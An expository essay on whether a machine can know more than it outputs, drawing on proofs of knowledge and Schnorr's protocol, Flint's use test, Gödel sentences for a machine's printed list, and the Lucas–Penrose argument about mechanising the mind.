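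The counting machine knows its tally by this test, because a copying routine can print the strokes. But the result depends on what the extractor is allowed to do. If it can only choose inputs and read outputs, it learns only whether each tally is odd or even, unless it can also count the machine's steps.

The extractor has to be efficient, because one with unlimited time could factor any number it found on a tape. Feige and colleagues likewise assume that A has limited computing power, because an unlimited machine would automatically know everything about its inputs. Even an efficient extractor can factor a small number, so if it reads 8633 from a machine's tape and prints 89 and 97, this shows only that the machine had 8633. Extraction is evidence of a machine's knowledge only when the extractor could not have computed the result on its own.

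An observer can work out what a machine knows from its answers, even if the machine never prints that knowledge. Suppose a machine has the factors of 8633 and uses them to find square roots modulo 8633, that is, numbers whose squares leave a given remainder on division by 8633. An observer secretly chooses 10, squares it and asks for a square root of 100. The four possible answers are 10, 4084, 4549 and 8623. If the machine returns 4549, the observer subtracts 10 to get 4539, then finds the greatest common divisor of 4539 and 8633, which is 89, a factor of 8633. The answer 4084 also gives him a factor in this way, but 10 and 8623 do not. Because the machine doesn't know which root he started from, he has an even chance of finding a factor with each question, and he can try again with another number if he fails.

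The observer has to choose the questions. If the machine chose them, it could pick the roots first, square them and present the squares as problems it had solved, without having the factors. Feige and colleagues use a similar example to show that a verifier shouldn't accept such a performance as proof.

The machine may not even need to print whole roots. Goldreich and Petrank explain that Bob could factor a certain kind of number by choosing other numbers and learning only the last binary digit of each one's root, which shows whether the root is odd or even. He would need about as many answers as the number he is factoring has binary digits.

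A machine might know a secret in a way that a verifier cannot detect, so Feige and colleagues found that they couldn't require the verifier to accept a machine's proof if, and only if, the machine knows the secret. Instead, they defined a valid procedure by two conditions. First, a machine that has the secret and follows the instructions must almost always convince the verifier. Second, there must be a single extractor that can almost certainly obtain the secret from any machine with a real chance of convincing the verifier. Because the same extractor must work on every such machine, it has little to gain from studying any particular machine's program or notes. It only needs to be able to reset the machine and run it again.

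In *On Defining Proofs Of Knowledge* (1992), Bellare and Goldreich argued that the commonly cited formal definitions of this idea were inadequate for some of the applications that used them, and proposed a replacement. Cryptographers now usually allow the extractor more time with a machine that convinces the verifier less often, as long as the machine succeeds more often than it would by guessing.

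### Schnorr's protocol

A procedure that Claus Schnorr published at the end of the 1980s shows how extraction works. *What the heck is a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge* (Stinson, 2016) describes the general setting, in which Alice has a private key and everyone can see a public key calculated from it. It is easy to check that the two keys belong together, but infeasible to find the private key from the public one.

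With small numbers we can do the whole calculation by hand. All the public values are remainders on division by 23. The powers of 2 repeat after eleven steps, since 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1, so we can do the arithmetic on exponents modulo 11. The machine's secret is 7. Its public value is 13, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 13. (Anyone could find this secret by trying eleven exponents. In practice, the numbers are far too large for that.)

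The machine first picks a random number, called a nonce, which it will use only once. Say it picks 5. It computes 2⁵ = 32, divides by 23 and sends the verifier the remainder, 9. This value is the machine's "commitment", because it fixes the nonce without making it easy to find. The verifier replies with a challenge, a random number c from 0 to 10. The machine multiplies the challenge by its secret, 7, adds the nonce and sends back s = 5 + 7c, modulo 11. The verifier then checks that 2ˢ equals 9 × 13ᶜ, modulo 23. The two sides should agree because, modulo 23, 9 equals 2⁵ and 13 equals 2⁷.

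| Challenge c | Answer s | 2ˢ modulo 23 | 9 × 13ᶜ modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 + 21 = 26, which leaves 4 | 16 | 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves 16 |
| 8 | 5 + 56 = 61, which leaves 6 | 18 | 9 × 2 = 18 |

In an ordinary run, the verifier sends only one of these challenges, but the extractor gets answers to both. It lets the machine send its commitment, saves the machine's configuration, sends the challenge 3 and receives 4. Then it restores the saved configuration and sends the challenge 8. Since the configuration is the same, the machine still uses the nonce 5, and it answers 6. The extractor subtracts the first answer from the second, which cancels the nonce. The difference between the answers, 6 − 4 = 2, must equal the secret times the difference between the challenges, 8 − 3 = 5, modulo 11. The extractor therefore finds that the secret is 7, since 5 × 7 = 35 leaves a remainder of 2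 when divided by 11.

Running the machine twice from the beginning would not work, because it would pick a new nonce the second time. Suppose the second nonce is 1. The answer to the challenge 8 is then 1 + 56 = 57, which is 2 modulo 11. The same calculation gives (2 − 4)/(8 − 3), which is 4 modulo 11 and not the secret. The extractor must therefore rewind the machine to a point after it has chosen the nonce. A verifier at the other end of a network can't do this, which is why the machine can convince him without revealing its secret. The machine's builder must make sure it never uses a nonce twice, since two ordinary runs with the same nonce would be enough to reveal the secret.

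A verifier who follows the rules gets nothing from a single run that he couldn't have produced himself. Suppose he sees the commitment 9, the challenge 3 and the answer 4. He could have produced these numbers without the secret by working backwards. He would pick the challenge 3 and the answer 4 first, then calculate the commitment that satisfies the check. Modulo 23, that commitment is 2⁴ divided by 13³, or 16 divided by 12, which is 9. If a record of a run could reveal the secret, this made-up record would reveal it too, and anyone could find the secret from the public value alone.

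The live run is convincing because the prover must send the commitment before he learns the challenge. A cheat who has prepared the commitment 9 for the challenge 3 will be caught if the verifier sends any other challenge. His chance of success is one in eleven, and in a real system it is negligible. The extractor could recover the secret from any machine able to answer two different challenges after the same commitment. The verifier never sees this happen. As Feige and colleagues put it, his evidence is circumstantial, because he infers from a successful run that the machine would probably have succeeded with other challenges.

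This example also shows why the internal-state test is too easy to pass for cryptography. The public value 13 determines the secret, so by that test a verifier that stores only 13 knows the secret just as the machine does. With large numbers, the extraction test distinguishes the two, because rewinding the machine produces the secret, while nobody knows a feasible way to compute it from the public value alone.

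The extraction test doesn't require the secret to be written anywhere in the machine. A machine could have no 7 in its notes and no routine for multiplying by 7, just a ready-made commitment, 9, and a list of the correct answers to all eleven challenges. The extractor could still obtain 7 from it by the same method as before. A copying routine would print the list, but the reader would still have to work out the secret from it.

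Feige and colleagues studied proofs that reveal even less. They imagine a mathematician who convinces a sceptic that he has settled Fermat's last theorem, which was still open in 1987, without revealing whether he has a proof or a counterexample. They call the example technically inaccurate, but they prove a similar result. For the large class of yes-or-no questions where a short certificate can confirm either answer, a machine that has the certificate can prove that it knows the answer without revealing it.

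### Knowledge by use

An extractor may obtain information that the machine itself never uses. We could also require that the information be able to guide what the machine does. Some philosophical theories of belief include a similar requirement.

In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Flint (2021) looks for a physical definition of knowledge that would apply to any region of matter. He tries several and finds counterexamples to each. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, he considers defining knowledge as whatever brings about effective action towards a goal.

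Flint begins with a computer that searches the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. As the computer collects observations, it settles on an estimate of the satellite's position. Its chance of success then depends heavily on whether the satellite is there. Before the observations, its chance depended much less on where the satellite was. Flint suggests that we might measure knowledge by this growing dependence on how the world is.

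This leads to a test in which we "kidnap" the system. We let it adapt to one environment, suddenly move it to another, and compare its performance with how it would have done if it had started there. Flint applies this to go-karts. A computer-driven kart that has used its camera to plan for a right turn will do badly if we replace the turn with a left one at the last moment, because it had accumulated knowledge of the right turn. Another kart drives straight ahead until it hits a wall, then corrects its course and continues. Switching the turn doesn't affect how well it does. Adding a recorder that stores data from many sensors doesn't change how this kart drives, so by this test the recorder adds no knowledge.

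We can do the same to the counting machine. If it has read 1011 and we replace the input with 0000 before it checks its strokes, it will still print "odd", although it would have printed "even" if it had started with 0000. If we replace the input with 0100 instead, it will print "odd", just as it would have if it had started with 0100. So the machine's output depends on whether the tally was odd, but not on whether it was three or one. The number of strokes does affect how many steps the machine takes, and someone who counts those steps as part of what it does could say that it uses the whole tally. The use test therefore gives a definite result only if we specify what counts as part of what the system does.

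Schnorr's machine passes the test. If we changed its secret from 7 to 6, it would answer the challenge 3 with 5 + 18 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 1, and the verifier would reject the answer. The machine uses its secret to answer every challenge except 0, but never prints the secret.

In Flint's counterexample, the crew of a sailing ship makes an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. By the use test, there was therefore no knowledge on board. Flint finds this strange, since we could have boarded the ship and watched the crew draw the map.

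The example refutes the view that information must guide an action before it counts as knowledge. It is less of a problem for the view that information only has to be *able* to guide an action. The ship's helmsman could read a map, and he could have steered by this one if the ship had stayed afloat. On this second view, the ship had knowledge of the coast until it sank. After that, the map still contained the shape of the coast, but the ship had no crew who could act on it.

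A commenter on Flint's post objected that the same reasoning would apply to the kart with the recorder, because we could open the recorder and find accurate data, just as we could board the ship and find an accurate map. He proposed two senses of containing knowledge, one that ignores whether any agent has access to it and one that depends on how easily a particular agent could get it out. He added that the map is also closer to being useful, because someone would have to compute the shape of the track from the recorder's data.

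The commenter is right that we need to say who has access, but the two cases also differ in how they are built. The ship already has someone on board who can read the map and turn the wheel. The kart's recorder isn't connected to its steering, so we would have to rebuild the kart before the data could guide it. If we allow any amount of rebuilding, every system can use whatever information it contains, and the use test becomes a version of the extraction test. The two tests differ only if the use test requires that the system be able to use the information with the parts and connections it already has.

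With that restriction, the use test fits many ordinary judgements about knowledge, but it is hard to apply to programs. Because of Rice's theorem, we may read and understand a note without knowing whether the machine could ever act on it.

### The tests compared

A machine can pass any of these tests without reporting what it knows. The tests' results differ most for facts that the machine's internal state determines but that no feasible procedure could recover. The table shows the results, with a separate column for algorithmic knowledge. The results in the internal-state column are for a system whose records are reliable.

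| System and fact | Internal state | Algorithmic knowledge | Extraction | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting machine, after 1011: the tally is three | Yes | No, only that it is odd | Yes, with access to the work tape | No, only that it is odd, if we judge by the output |
| Machine that stores 8633 and has no factoring routine: the factors | Yes | No | Yes, but the extractor does the factoring | No |
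| Machine that stores a 600-digit number nobody can factor: the factors | Yes | No | No, by any known method | No |
| Schnorr's machine, with large numbers: its secret | Yes | Only if it has a routine for questions about the secret | Yes, by rewinding | Yes |
| Verifier with only the public value, with large numbers: the secret | Yes | No | No, by any known method | No |
| Go-kart with an unconnected recorder: the shape of the track | Yes, if the data determine it | No | Yes, if the shape is feasible to compute from the data | No |
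| Flint's ship, before it sinks: the shape of the coast | Yes | Yes, if the crew can read the map | Yes | Yes, if it is enough that the crew could steer by the map |
| Flint's ship, on the seabed with the map intact: the shape of the coast | Yes | No | Yes, if a diver can reach the map | No |

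## Truths a machine would make false by printing them

Schnorr's machine never prints its secret because its builder gave it no instruction to do so, and the builder could add one. But a machine would make some truths false by printing them, such as "The output tape of this machine is blank." The counting machine's output tape is blank, but the machine never derives this. The cases that matter for knowledge are those in which a machine derives such a truth on its work tape and still cannot print it without making it false.

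### A machine that never prints anything

Suppose a machine's table contains no instruction that writes on the output tape. By the recursion theorem, the machine can obtain its own table. It checks every line, finds no printing instruction, writes "This machine never prints anything" on its work tape, and halts. The sentence is true, and the machine reached it by a method that would have found a printing instruction if there had been one. (The method doesn't conflict with Turing's result about printing. If a table contains a printing instruction, the check can't tell whether the machine will ever use it.)

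The machine would make its sentence false by printing it, a paraphrase, a French translation or even a single stroke. Reprogramming the machine would not help. When we changed the counting machine to print its tally on the input 1011, the tally was still three, but changing the silent machine to print its sentence would make the sentence false. A second machine, however, can take the first machine's table as input, run the same check and truthfully print "That machine never prints anything."

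People can produce similar sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* recounts that D. J. O'Connor discussed the utterance "I am not speaking now" in 1948, and that L. Jonathan Cohen, two years later, defined a pragmatic paradox as a statement that its own utterance falsifies. But someone who writes "I am not speaking now" may well be telling the truth, because writing is not speaking. The silent machine can report only by printing. An observer who sees that it has halted with a blank output tape can conclude that it never prints anything, but the machine has not reported this.

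The example proves that a machine can derive a truth that no change to its program would enable it to print truthfully. The proof depends only on the check of the table being correct, not on the soundness of any mathematical theory. But the example is very limited, since the machine can't report anything else either.

### Two buttons and two lights

The mathematician Benja Fallenstein has described a case in which answers can still be given. Someone takes a test that supposedly measures how well she understands simple electric circuits. She has a red button and a green button in front of her, with a red light and a green light above them. The red button turns on the green light, and the green button turns on the red one. She must predict which light will come on and press the button of the same colour.

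The person taking the test cannot pass, however well she understands the wiring. Once she has decided to press the red button, she knows that the green light will come on. But the test lets her report this only by pressing the green button, which would turn on the red light. She could give the right answer aloud while pressing the red button, and so could an onlooker who had seen the wiring diagram.

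In 1964 Michael Scriven used a more elaborate version of this situation to argue that some choices are unpredictable. His "Predictor" has all the data, laws and calculating capacity needed to predict other people's choices. "Avoider" has the same resources and uses them to work out the prediction and do something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected that Predictor and Avoider might not both be able to finish, because the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. This objection doesn't affect the two buttons, because the circuit calculates nothing. Pressing a button both makes the prediction and causes the result.

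The button example therefore shows that a person can know an answer and be unable to give it in the form a test requires. Like the silent machine, the example needs no assumption about whether a theory is sound. It depends on an unusual arrangement in which giving an answer changes the right answer. Gödel produced a similar effect with ordinary statements about numbers.

### How to construct a Gödel sentence

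A machine can print most sentences without affecting whether they are true. For printing to make a sentence false, the sentence must be about its own printing. The logician Raymond Smullyan invented a simple language in which such a sentence can be written. In the version given in The Universe of Discourse's *World's shortest explanation of Gödel's theorem* (2009), a machine prints strings of symbols, some of which are statements about what it prints.

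| String | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `P*x` | At some step, the machine prints `x`. |
| `NP*x` | At no step does the machine print `x`. |
| `PR*x` | At some step, the machine prints `xx`. |
| `NPR*x` | At no step does the machine print `xx`. |

So `NPR*AB` is true exactly if `ABAB` never appears in the output. If we replace `AB` with `NPR*`, we get `NPR*NPR*`, which is true exactly if `NPR*NPR*` itself never appears in the output. If the machine prints this string, it prints a falsehood. So a machine that prints only truths never prints it, which makes the string a truth that the machine leaves out.

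Smullyan could decide what his strings meant, but Gödel had to work with the language of arithmetic, which is about numbers. He gave every expression its own number, so that a claim about a sentence could be expressed as a claim about its number. Arithmetic can also describe the steps of a computation. For any machine, we can therefore write an arithmetical formula, Printed(x), that is true of a number if and only if the machine at some step prints the sentence with that number.

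We also need a sentence that refers to its own number. Assadi and Salehi (2020), in *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences*, give a proof that such sentences exist, based on putting a formula's own number in place of its variable. In English, the formula we need is:

"The machine never prints the sentence we get by putting the number x in place of the variable in formula number x."

Suppose this is formula number 500. (The real number would be enormous.) If we put 500 in place of the variable, we get:

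"The machine never prints the sentence we get by putting the number 500 in place of the variable in formula number 500."

To find out which sentence this is about, we take formula number 500 and put 500 in place of its variable. The result is the sentence we have just written. That sentence is therefore true exactly if the machine never prints it, which makes it a Gödel sentence for the machine's printed list. If we call it G and write ⌜G⌝ for its number, even a very weak system of arithmetic can prove

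G ↔ ¬Printed(⌜G⌝),

where ↔ means "if and only if" and ¬ means "not".

The proof establishes only that G and ¬Printed(⌜G⌝) are both true or both false. They are different sentences, so a machine could print one and not the other. People often describe G as a sentence that "says of itself" that the machine never prints it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against taking such descriptions too literally.

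Lajevardi and Salehi (2023) point out in *On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* that a sentence asserting its own unprovability can be false even if it is unprovable. This can happen when the theory that proves the sentence equivalent to its own unprovability proves falsehoods. Gödel seems to infer the truth of such a sentence from its unprovability in the informal introduction to his 1931 paper, although his technical results don't depend on that inference.

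A theorem of Assadi and Salehi provides an extreme example. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. If PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. But the enlarged theory proves that it is itself inconsistent, and hence that it can prove everything, including 0 = 1. It also proves that 0 = 1 is false. So it proves that 0 = 1 holds if and only if it cannot prove 0 = 1, because it disproves both sides. By the usual standard, this equivalence makes "0 = 1" a statement of its own unprovability in the theory. The theory indeed can't prove 0 = 1, but 0 = 1 is still false. For the machines below, the corresponding equivalence follows from weak arithmetic whose theorems are all true, so the equivalence is true as well.

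### A machine that leaves out one theorem

With this construction, we can build a machine that derives a Gödel sentence G for its own printed list. The machine first obtains its own description and uses it to write the formula Printed(x) for itself. It then constructs G and stores it on the work tape. Next, it derives the theorems of PA one by one, compares each with G symbol by symbol, and prints the theorem unless the two are identical.

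G turns out to be a theorem of PA, for the following reasons.

1. The machine never prints G, because it prints a theorem only after finding that the theorem differs from G.
2. PA can prove this fact about the machine. Constructing G takes a finite number of steps, which PA can verify one by one. A proof by induction then shows that the machine doesn't print G at any later step. So ¬Printed(⌜G⌝) is a theorem of PA.
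3. PA also proves that G is equivalent to ¬Printed(⌜G⌝), so G is a theorem too.

The machine eventually derives every theorem of PA, including G, on its work tape. G matches the stored sentence, so the machine goes on to the next theorem without printing it. G is true because the machine never prints it.

The truth of G doesn't depend on PA being sound, or even consistent. If PA were inconsistent, the machine would print every arithmetical sentence except G, and G would still be true. The soundness of PA matters only for the sentences the machine does print, which are all true if PA proves no falsehoods.

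G is provable, although Gödel sentences are famous for being unprovable. The usual argument for unprovability applies to a list that contains every theorem of PA. If a Gödel sentence for that list were a theorem, it would be on the list and therefore false. The argument doesn't apply to G because our machine's list contains every theorem except G.

A slight change to the construction gives a sentence that PA can't prove. Suppose we add "and 0 = 0" to the formula, then put in the new formula's number. The resulting sentence, H, is another Gödel sentence for the same printed list, since it is true exactly if the machine never prints it. But H differs from G, so the machine would print H if PA proved it. By the usual argument, H is therefore not a theorem if PA is consistent. The machine then prints neither sentence, but it derives G and never derives H. Halbach and Visser discuss this sort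 of sensitivity more generally in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*. The properties of supposedly self-referential sentences depend on how we number expressions, which formulas we choose and how we construct the sentences.

The obvious objection to the example is that the machine reports the information in G without printing G. It prints "G and 0 = 0", which is a theorem of PA but a different string from G. Printing it doesn't make G false, because G concerns only the printing of G itself. The machine also prints "not not G", and even ¬Printed(⌜G⌝), the arithmetical statement that it never prints G. Anyone who reads these can infer G immediately.

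Making the machine leave out every sentence that PA proves equivalent to G would not fix this if G is a theorem. PA proves any two of its theorems equivalent, so the machine would have to leave out every theorem, including 0 = 0, and we would be back to a machine that never prints anything.

### A machine that reasons in one theory and prints in another

A machine keeps information off its output tape only if it derives something that does not follow from what it prints. Suppose a machine reasons from the axioms of PA and Con(PA), the arithmetical statement that PA is consistent, but prints a sentence only if it has found a derivation that doesn't use Con(PA) as an axiom. Its printed list then consists of the theorems of PA, while its internal list also contains Con(PA). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent.

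Let G now be a Gödel sentence for this machine's printed list. The machine can derive G on its work tape as follows.

1. Suppose that this machine prints G. Then PA proves G.
2. PA can check the derivation of G and the machine's program, so PA also proves that the machine prints G.
3. Since PA proves G, and proves that G is equivalent to ¬Printed(⌜G⌝), it also proves that the machine never prints G.
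4. PA is therefore inconsistent. This contradicts Con(PA), so the machine never prints G.
5. By the equivalence, G is true.

Only the fourth step uses the further axiom. PA by itself proves "If Con(PA), then G", and the machine supplies the missing condition.

If PA is consistent, the machine never prints G. It also never prints a sentence from which PA can derive G, because PA would then prove G as well. So it doesn't print "G and 0 = 0" or "not not G", both of which the previous machine printed. It doesn't print Con(PA) either, since PA proves it equivalent to G.

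The machine prints "If Con(PA), then G", because that sentence is a theorem of PA. A reader who already believes that PA is consistent can therefore conclude that G is true, but no one can reach that conclusion from the printed sentences and the axioms of PA alone.

The machine derives G whether or not its axioms are true. For G to be true and unprinted, PA must be consistent. If it were inconsistent, the machine would print everything, including G, and G would be false. For the internal list to contain no contradictions, PA plus Con(PA) must also be consistent. *On Arithmetical Truth of the Self-Referential Sentences* (2016) notes that, for theories in general, this condition is strictly stronger than the consistency of the original theory. If PA is sound, as mathematicians generally believe, then Con(PA) is true and all these conditions hold. The machine will then never print "not G" either,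 because "not G" would be false.

The further axiom also has to express consistency in the ordinary way. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser introduced a modified definition of provability, in which a derivation of a sentence counts only if no derivation with a smaller number proves the sentence's negation. If PA is consistent, his definition and the ordinary one yield the same theorems. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory can prove its own "consistency" expressed in Rosser's terms. Adding that statement to PA would give the machine no new theorems, so G would never appear on its work tape.

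We can reprogram the machine to print everything it derives. It will then print G, and G will still be true, because G is about the old program. The reprogrammed machine is like the second machine that reported on the silent one. But the new program has its own Gödel sentence, G′, which is true exactly if that program never prints it. If PA with Con(PA) is consistent, the new machine never prints G′, and it never derives G′ either, because it prints everything it derives.

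We could get G′ onto the work tape but not the output tape by adding the axiom that PA with Con(PA) is consistent and again preventing the machine from printing anything that depends on the new axiom. We could repeat this indefinitely, because every consistent extension of PA whose axioms an algorithm can recognise is incomplete. Every machine that prints only arithmetical truths has a true Gödel sentence that it doesn't print, but it can have derived that sentence only if its internal list goes beyond its printed list.

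### Blindspots

We can also construct an unprintable truth without numbering any expressions. On the input 1011, the counting machine's tally is three, but it prints only "odd". So the sentence "The tally is three, and this machine never reports that the tally is three" is true. We could reprogram the machine to print its tally, but no program could make it print this whole sentence truthfully, because printing the first half would make the second half false. For any truth p that a machine doesn't report, we can construct the same kind of sentence, "p, and this machine never reports that p."

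Such sentences resemble what the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls blindspots. Dodd (2017) defines an epistemic blindspot as a consistent proposition that a particular individual cannot know at a particular time. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is "I am a poet but I do not know it." Other people may know that this is true of the speaker, but the speaker cannot.

Nobody can know both that p is true and that he himself doesn't know p. Alonzo Church gave the proof in a referee's report in 1945, and Frederic Fitch published it in 1963. It assumes that someone who knows a conjunction knows both parts of it, and that whatever anyone knows is true. Suppose someone knows that p is true and that he doesn't know p. By the first assumption, he knows p, and he also knows that he doesn't know p. By the second, it is true that he doesn't know p, which is a contradiction.

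The corresponding assumptions for reporting are that a machine that prints a conjunction reports both parts, and that the machine is sound. An unsound machine could print the sentence about its tally, but the sentence would then be false. The first assumption depends on what counts as a report. If only the exact sentence "The tally is three", printed on its own, counts, then a machine could truthfully print "The tally is three, and this machine never prints that sentence on its own." The same distinction applies to the machine that leaves out one theorem but prints "G and 0 = 0".

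A machine may be able to derive a truth that it would make false by reporting it. With some extra instructions, the counting machine could count its strokes, check its table and derive on its work tape that the tally is three and that it never reports this. But a sound machine could not derive "The tally is three, and this machine never derives that the tally is three", if deriving a conjunction counts as deriving both parts.

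The medieval philosopher John Buridan gave a simpler example for belief, "You do not believe this sentence." The sentence is false if you believe it and true if you don't. Someone else who knows your opinions can work out whether it is true, but you can't believe it without being wrong. It is therefore not an example of a true belief that you are unable to report.

A machine can still report that it is leaving something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can rationally believe that either the number of stars is even and he doesn't believe it is, or the number is odd and he doesn't believe it is. He couldn't rationally believe either alternative alone. Similarly, if the counting machine receives only four-digit inputs, we could make it print "The tally is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and this machine never reports which." The sentence remains true after the machine prints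 it, and a reader learns that there is a tally without learning what it is.

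## Whether what a machine prints measures what it understands

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that the human mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of the argument in books from 1989 and 1994. If Lucas and Penrose are right, for any sound machine there is an arithmetical truth that people can understand and the machine cannot. Their evidence is that the machine never outputs this truth. But a machine can derive a Gödel sentence for the list of sentences it prints and keep it on its work tape without printing it, so the argument needs a premise connecting what a machine prints with what it understands.

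### Lucas's argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* summarises Lucas's reasoning. With every premise written out, it runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a human mind is a machine that produces truths of arithmetic.
2. The sentences that the machine outputs are the theorems of some formal system, that is, a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof.
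3. If this system is consistent and contains a moderate amount of arithmetic, it doesn't prove its own Gödel sentence, so the machine never outputs that sentence.
4. If a machine never outputs a sentence, it cannot see that the sentence is true.
5. A human can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
6. The human mind is therefore not this machine, and the same reasoning applies to any other machine.

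The encyclopedia's summary doesn't list the fourth step separately. It goes straight from what the machine cannot produce to what a human can see.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's output doesn't defeat the argument, because the new machine has its own Gödel sentence. Lucas pointed out that even a machine with a routine for adding infinitely many Gödel sentences has another that the routine doesn't add. He described his argument as a schema for refuting each proposed machine.

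But the argument judges the machine by its output and the human by his insight. If we judged people by their output too, they would also have gaps. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would be inconsistent if he asserted it, so it is true, and other people can say so. It would be odd to conclude from Lucas's silence that he doesn't understand it.

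Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains why the debate usually concerns only outputs. The precise question is whether some Turing machine could output exactly the mathematical sentences that an idealised human mind could. According to Koellner, everyone in the debate treats the sentences such a mind can output as the same as those it can prove by any means. The mind's output therefore includes, by definition, everything it can prove.

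The fourth step is reasonable if "output" has this broad sense. It is false if "output" means what the machine prints.

### Simulated mathematicians at an output terminal

Jesse Mazer illustrated this difference in a 2013 online discussion by imagining a community of mathematicians who live inside a computer simulation and receive no input from outside. They might be detailed copies of human minds. When they agree that they have proved a proposition, they can enter it at a special terminal, and the list of entries is the only output people outside receive.

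The simulated world also has a supercomputer whose memory keeps growing. At a scheduled time, a string describing the initial state and rules of the whole simulation appears in its memory. The mathematicians can test this string by using it to re-run their history and comparing the result with their records, although the re-run always lags behind the present. They can also use the string to construct a Gödel sentence for the terminal's list.

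The people in the simulation understand this sentence to mean, in effect, that they will never enter it at the terminal as a truth. It would be false if they entered it, but it is true as long as they never do, and they can discuss this and agree on it. Someone outside who sees only the list of sentences they entered would notice that a truth was missing and might wrongly infer that nobody in the simulation had grasped it.

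The mathematicians can be no more confident in the sentence than they are that none of them will ever enter it. They also have to trust that the string describes their world correctly. They could improve their evidence by fitting the terminal with a lock that rejects this one sentence, much as the machine described earlier leaves out one theorem. Anyone who rejects the whole example by denying that simulated people understand anything has, as Mazer observed, assumed the conclusion that Gödel's theorem was supposed to establish.

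Benja Fallenstein, whose two-button example makes a similar point, applied the argument to real people. Suppose humanity has become consistent and writes every theorem it finds on a list. Suppose it also discovers that it lives in a simulation, and obtains the program. It can then write down a Gödel sentence for its list. If someone adds this sentence to the list, the list contains a falsehood. If nobody does, the sentence is true, and people can see that it is. Fallenstein concludes that the list does not correctly formalise what humanity understands to be true.

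Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of human intelligence*, makes the same distinction in a dialogue between a person, P, and an experimenter, E. E gives P the description of a machine T and tells him that T computes everything P prints. P believes he is sound, so he reasons that if T computes him, T must also be sound and its Gödel sentence must be true. E points out that T "only computes what you print, not what you can meta-prove", and when E asks whether P actually prints the Gödel sentence, P has to admit that he doesn't.

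Mazer's mathematicians have good evidence about which program they are, while P has only E's word for it. P can prove that *if* T computes him and he is sound, then T's Gödel sentence is true, but he doesn't know that the condition holds. Savelyev presents the dialogue as a flawed first attempt, then defends a repaired argument, which concludes that if people are sound in a certain limited respect, some human thought is not computable. So defenders of machines are not the only ones who distinguish printing from proving.

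### Replacing "assert" with "think"

Another participant in the 2013 discussion objected that Mazer's answer depends on the idea of output. Mazer had compared the mathematicians' Gödel sentence to a statement that a particular person will never *assert* that very statement. If we replace "assert" with "think", the statement works like Buridan's "You do not believe this sentence", and keeping quiet no longer helps the person.

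This is the strongest objection to Mazer's argument, and we can make it exact for a Turing machine. Suppose whenever a machine derives a sentence, it writes the sentence on its work tape after a special mark. The marked sentences form its internal list. Anyone with the machine's program can list them by running the program and reading the work tape at every step. The internal list is therefore computably enumerable, which means some program can print its members one after another, though it may never finish.

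It follows that arithmetic has a formula, Derived(x), that is true of a number exactly if the machine at some step derives the sentence with that number. By the usual construction there is a sentence, G\*, for which PA proves

G\* ↔ ¬Derived(⌜G\*⌝).

If the machine derived G\*, G\* would be false. So if its internal list is sound, the machine never derives G\*, and G\* is therefore true. The machine never derives "not G\*" either, because that sentence is false.

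If the internal list contains everything that follows from its members and the axioms of PA, its consistency is enough to guarantee that G\* is not on it. The argument is much the same as for the printed theorems of PA.

The machine described earlier reasons with Con(PA) but prints only theorems of PA, so it has an internal list of the sentences it derives and a shorter list of those it prints. Each list has its own Gödel sentence. The machine derives the Gödel sentence for the printed list but doesn't print it. If the internal list is sound, the machine neither derives nor prints the Gödel sentence for that list. A machine can know more than it prints, but the larger list still has a Gödel sentence.

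Real reasoners change their minds, and a machine can also revise its output. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (Savelyev, 2022) studies machines that can add a sentence to a list or withdraw one at each step. A sentence is stable if the machine adds it at some step and never withdraws it afterwards.

A machine that can withdraw claims can list the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, search for one, and withdraw the claim if it finds one. If it does this for every equation of this kind, the claims it never withdraws will be exactly the true ones. No program could print exactly those claims without ever withdrawing any.

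The machine could treat the Gödel sentence for its printed list in the same way. It would add the sentence without a proof, check the output tape, and withdraw the entry if the sentence ever appeared there. If the sentence never appeared, the entry would be stable and true. But no one could establish this at any step just from the fact that the machine had not yet withdrawn the entry.

Allowing a machine to revise its output gives it access to more truths, but even these lists are incomplete. Savelyev proves that for any sound list of stable entries, we can use the machine's program to construct a true arithmetical sentence that the list doesn't prove.

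Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, so any list of only true sentences that arithmetic can define leaves out some truth. This limit still applies if a machine's understanding depends in some complicated way on its whole internal state rather than on marked sentences, provided that arithmetic can define which sentences the machine understands.

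Fallenstein suspected that a formula for what humanity understands would have to describe the individual neurons in every human mind, and would be far too long for anyone to read. Fallenstein also guessed, without much confidence, that no finite formula could describe what minds of unlimited size understand. If the first guess is right, there may be a sentence that humanity could never correctly believe, but people wouldn't recognise it as such.

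### Knowing that one is sound

Lucas could restate his argument in terms of the internal list: the machine can't think that G\* is true, and we can see that it is. This version doesn't depend on what the machine prints, so pointing to Mazer's mathematicians doesn't answer it. But we can see that G\* is true only if we know that the machine's internal list is sound, or at least consistent. If the machine is supposed to model our own minds, we have to know this about ourselves.

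Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, which Koellner analyses, he argued that if someone knows with mathematical certainty that all the sentences a machine produces are true, then he also knows that its axioms are consistent, which the machine doesn't produce. So no machine that he can prove to be sound produces exactly the mathematics that he can prove. But some machine might do so if he can't prove that it is sound.

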